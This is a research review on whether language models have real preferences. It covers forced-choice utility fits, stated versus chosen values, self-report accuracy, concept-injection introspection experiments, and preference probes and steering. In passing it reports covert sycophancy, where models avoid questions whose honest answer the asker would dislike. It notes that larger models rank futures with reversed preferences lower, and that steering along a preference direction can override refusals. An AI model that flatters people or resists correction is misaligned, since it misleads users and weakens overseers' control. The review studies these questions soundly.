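Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair. They conclude that such preferences largely result from how researchers ask about them.

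Other changes of format also affected models' answers. Reversing the order of the options in an opinion survey, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries. When models compared cover letters written in different cultural styles, asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

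Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them or embedded them in software logs. Both sets of results can be correct, because Mazeika and colleagues always kept the forced choice, which Khan and colleagues removed. A correlation across hundreds of outcomes can also stay high while close comparisons, such as those between nationalities, change.

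They disagree about the linking rule. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny valuing one nationality above another when asked outright, and they take its forced choices to reveal that it does. On the other view, the neutral answer is accurate and the forced choices only break ties. Random tie-breaking wouldn't produce a stable ranking of countries, but a consistent way of breaking ties isn't necessarily a value. Mazeika and colleagues accept this for models that always answer "A" when two outcomes are close. They interpret that habit as indifference and average it out by asking in both orders, which improves the fit. Averaging removes a tie-break that depends on position but not one that depends on a country's name.

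Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how the permitted answers affect the agreement between a model's stated and chosen values. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, was more important, then had them choose actions in 3,000 dilemmas where such values conflicted. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation between the stated and the chosen order was about 0.2 when the model had to choose one of the two options every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" to the abstract questions. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

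The rise occurred because the neutral answers removed comparisons on which the model had no firm view. The fall is probably weak evidence about values either way, since many models chose a side so rarely that hardly any data remained for a ranking. Putting a model's own ranking into its instructions didn't reliably bring its choices into line, and for the Claude models it made the match worse. That result is harder to reconcile with the view that the stated order guides behaviour.

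### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model can state a preference for less poverty without having to act on it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models picked the shorter version of a tedious job, such as putting words in alphabetical order, more often than the shorter version of a creative one, such as inventing metaphors. Both this difference and the coherence of the models' choices grew with capability. The second result repeats the main finding of Mazeika and colleagues, using real tasks instead of imagined events.

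Models also avoided questions to which the asker would probably not welcome an honest answer. The estimated penalty was 310 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. By the usual formula, a question with this drawback would win about 14% of the time against one that was otherwise the same:

1 / (1 + 10^(310/400)) ≈ 0.14.

Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. The data don't quite support that name, because each model judged for itself which questions had unwelcome answers, and those questions may have other things in common.

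Wang and colleagues' label "leisure" needs more care. To find out what models do for fun, they let the models write anything they liked, then worked backwards to questions that would produce similar text. Nearly every model preferred those questions to all the other categories. The models might like certain subjects, or they might just tend to choose whatever leads to the text they were most likely to write anyway. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose, so their result holds in either case, and "leisure" works like Egan's gloss. They add that Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, also describe revealed preferences for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos, but on only five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency.

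### Would it work harder for what it prefers?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models make some effort to get what they want, as people usually do. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, using the same method as Mazeika and colleagues, and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece won. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. A panel of language models that didn't see the promise judged which piece was better.

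Pieces written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

A result like this could have many causes, but Zhou and Ackerman had tested the likeliest ones. They varied the prompt in three other ways:

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
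|---|---|
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause as the prize, compared with no named cause | 40.5% |

So the models could write better, the judges could tell when they did, and a sentence about the prize could affect the writing. The two prizes may still have been too similar, since many of the low-ranked outcomes were also lives saved, although promising a preferred outcome produced no better writing than promising nothing. The test also assumes that the models believed the promise, but they may have doubted that any sponsor existed.

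The experiment is still the best evidence that a coherent ranking needn't be a set of goals. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models give lower rankings to futures in which their strongest preferences have been reversed. They say this doesn't show that models resist such changes, and Zhou and Ackerman's result gives even less reason to infer resistance from a ranking. However, according to *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, which draws on 43,960 questions that each involve two values, a model's ranking of values sometimes predicts its behaviour in ordinary settings, but not consistently.

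### Asking the model about itself

Developers train models to be helpful and also to describe themselves as helpful, so a model's self-description may match its behaviour without depending on it. The best tests therefore give a model a tendency that it has never had to describe.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) credits Betley and colleagues (2025) with showing that models can describe behaviours they learned in fine-tuning, although nobody trained them to do so. It then tests how little training this takes, and finds that a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of change to a weight matrix, is enough. The adapter adds (a · x)b to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input and a and b are fixed lists of numbers, so it can only push the output along the direction b. A single steering vector then reproduced the whole effect. The directions differed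 from one topic to another, which suggests that the models had no general faculty for describing themselves.

This makes the model's report less independent of its behaviour than it seems. If one direction changes both what a model does and how it describes itself, the two will agree even without any introspection. The agreement is real and can be useful, but it is closer to repeated measurement of the same thing than to independent evidence.

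*Self-Interpretability* (2025) claims that language models can describe complex internal processes behind their decisions. The models learned the preferences of 100 invented agents from repeated decisions between two options, and then had to report what drove those decisions. Because the models were deciding on behalf of these agents, an accurate report shows that a model can describe a preference it has learned to apply, but does not show that it can describe what it wants.

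Self-reports are less accurate about tendencies that nobody planted. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' ratings of their own traits with how they acted in realistic scenarios. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits a higher rating went with less of the behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models' self-descriptions are mostly generic. Training models to predict their own behaviour helped, but it also changed the behaviour. On one test, the trained models' self-reports became more accurate, but so did predictions based on the average behaviour of other models, because training had made the models more typical. Only the self-reports' improvement beyond that of these predictions counts as self-knowledge.

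### Planting a thought and asking about it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) compared a model's reports with activations he had changed himself, rather than with its behaviour. For each of 50 words, he recorded the model's activations when it was asked to talk about the word and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the resulting vector to the activations while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. The model succeeded if it said yes before mentioning the word and then named the concept. If it had mentioned the word first, it could have inferred the injection from its own reply.

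Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the nine released models he tested, succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the nine reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The vectors weren't just making Opus 4.1 more agreeable, since injecting them didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions. Models trained only to predict text, and not as assistants, often reported a thought when none had been injected and did no better than chance overall.

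With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate is unlikely to be above 3%. A correct report is therefore at least about seven times as likely with an injection as without one (0.2/0.03). The lack of a correct report is about 0.8 times as likely with an injection as without one, which makes it very weak evidence against an injection. If models noticed their own goals about as well as they noticed these concepts, we should take it fairly seriously when a model volunteers a surprising goal, and give little weight to a denial.

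Follow-up studies agree that something real is happening but differ on how much:

- *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tried 821 concepts on a Qwen and a Llama model. Neither raised a false alarm in the control trials, but they often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept, with "apple" a favourite guess.
- *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B detected injections with 75.2% accuracy. When the prompt included a document in favour of model introspection, accuracy fell to 37.9%, largely because false alarms rose to 97%.
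- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to detect steering. The best detected 95.5% of cases and named 71.2% of new concepts, with no false alarms.

It also cites Lederman and Mahowald, who investigated a simpler explanation, that a steered model may assign unusually low probability to the text in front of it and infer that something is wrong. This would explain why models detect an injection without identifying it. Such a report could reveal tampering, but not what the model values.

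Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on goals. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply as if the model had written it. When he asked about the word afterwards, the model said it was an accident. But when he also injected a "bread" vector into the activations before that point, the model said it had intended the word. So its account of what it meant to say depends partly on its earlier activations, not only on the text. The account can also be false, since the model claimed to have intended a word that Lindsey had inserted.

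### From choices to a direction

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The researchers took this as direct evidence that models represent utilities internally. But the probes learned from the models' choices, so they were trained to agree with them. A probe could also predict choices by recognising an outcome's subject, if a model nearly always prefers some subjects to others.

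In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations predict its choices. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete, and fitted utilities to the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict those utilities from each model's activations on 4,000 tasks. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics left out of the training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A similar probe on a separate model that only encodes the content of a text did worse in every comparison.

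The more telling tests kept the task the same and changed what the model preferred. When Gemma was in its usual role as an assistant, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones on the same subjects. When Gemma was told to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. The scores from the text encoder didn't reverse. When the researchers told a model that it adored cheese, tasks about cheese scored higher, and across many such instructions the change in score closely followed the change in choices. These results are much better evidence than the original fit, because the labels used to fit the probe came from the model in its ordinary role.

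They then steered Gemma by adding the direction to its activations at one task and subtracting it at the other. The chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% with strong steering against it to 99% with strong steering towards it, while a random direction had no effect. Steering had no comparable effect on Qwen, although its probe had predicted choices better. Either the direction in Qwen indicates preferences without influencing choices, or the method of steering doesn't suit that kind of network, as Gilg and colleagues think possible.

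The best way to read a state often seems to differ from the best way to control it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment and found that the best direction for reading a concept differed from the best one for changing it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In Gemma, steering also worked best at a different layer (23) from the one where the probe predicted best (32).

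It is less clear what Gemma's direction measures. Gilg and colleagues call it an evaluative representation, meaning that it represents how favourable something is to the model in its current role. But it also gives true statements higher scores than false ones, and steering along it can override refusals. It might therefore measure a general willingness to go along with things, which would include preferring a task. They answer that steering can make a model choose a task that its assigned character would reject. This counts against simple obedience to the role, but not against general willingness. They also say that the direction isn't unique, because several directions at right angles to one another track the same preferences.

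Labels can also come from text that researchers ask a model to write, as with Anthropic's persona vectors. In a similar study described by Gilg and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with particular emotions and found directions for 171 emotions. In both cases, steering changed what the model wrote in line with the label. As with the thief's plan, though, a direction that shapes a story about a frightened character is not necessarily the model's own fear.

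Steering can help to choose between labels for a direction. For example, pushing along Gemma's preference direction made the evil character more evil but didn't measurably affect how evil the ordinary assistant was. If the direction represented evil, both should have changed, so the label "what the current character favours" fits the results better than "evil" does.

### A preference with nothing to read

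A model's words and choices may agree only because one follows the other. Berg (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tried to prevent this. He gave models two "zones" with no meaning of their own. While a model dealt with one zone, he steered its activations towards a pattern associated with good or bad states. He then switched the steering off and had the model choose a zone. The models favoured the zone linked to the pattern associated with good states.

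At first, steering could have shifted the choice through text, because it changed what the models wrote about each zone, and those words influenced the later choice. Berg therefore generated all the text without steering and added the pattern only to the intermediate results that a model stores for text it has already processed. The choice still shifted, in proportion to the strength of the steering. The effect was almost absent in a model without assistant training and appeared during a stage of training on preferred answers.

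This comes closer than the other studies to showing a link between an internal state and a choice that doesn't pass through words, but it doesn't show that the good pattern is a goal. Given tools to steer themselves, the models regularly removed a bad pattern that Berg had imposed, but they didn't tend to give themselves the good one. A system that sought good states should have done both. The results fit better with a system that avoids bad states, or with one that restores its normal condition. It would help to distinguish these two explanations if researchers imposed an unusually good pattern and checked whether the models removed that too.

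### Comparing the evidence on one value

Tedium would suit a combined test because nobody seems to have trained models to dislike it. Suppose a model usually picks the shorter of two lists to alphabetise. If it dislikes tedious work, a preference probe trained on other tasks should give the long list a low score, and steering along the probe's direction should make the model choose that list more often. The model should also say that it would rather not alphabetise the long list, and it should work more carefully when promised a shorter list as a reward. If only the last prediction failed, the rule linking values to effort would probably be wrong. If the probe gave the long list a high score and steering still worked, the direction would need a label other than "preference".

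These linking rules differ in how easily they fail:

| Evidence | What it can refute | Linking rule it relies on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choices between described outcomes | That the model's answers have no stable order | The model values what it picks | A consistent way of breaking ties looks like a value |
| Choices of tasks that the model then performs | That its preferences disappear when it has to do the work | The model values the tasks it picks | Familiar or easy output looks like a liking |
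| Quality of work for a promised outcome | That a preferred outcome motivates the model | The model believes the promise and tries harder for what it values | Disbelief in the promise hides a value |
| Descriptions of its own tendencies | That the model knows how it behaves | The description depends on the tendency | A stock description fits because the model is typical |
| Reports of injected concepts | That the model's reports never depend on its activations | The injected vector means the same to the model as to the researchers | The model notices a disturbance and guesses its content |
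| Probes | That preferences can be read from the activations by a simple rule | The number stands for the value and not for the subject | Labels taken from choices guarantee some agreement with choices |
| Steering | That the direction controls behaviour as its label predicts | Added activations work like the model's own | The model responds to a state that it never uses by itself |
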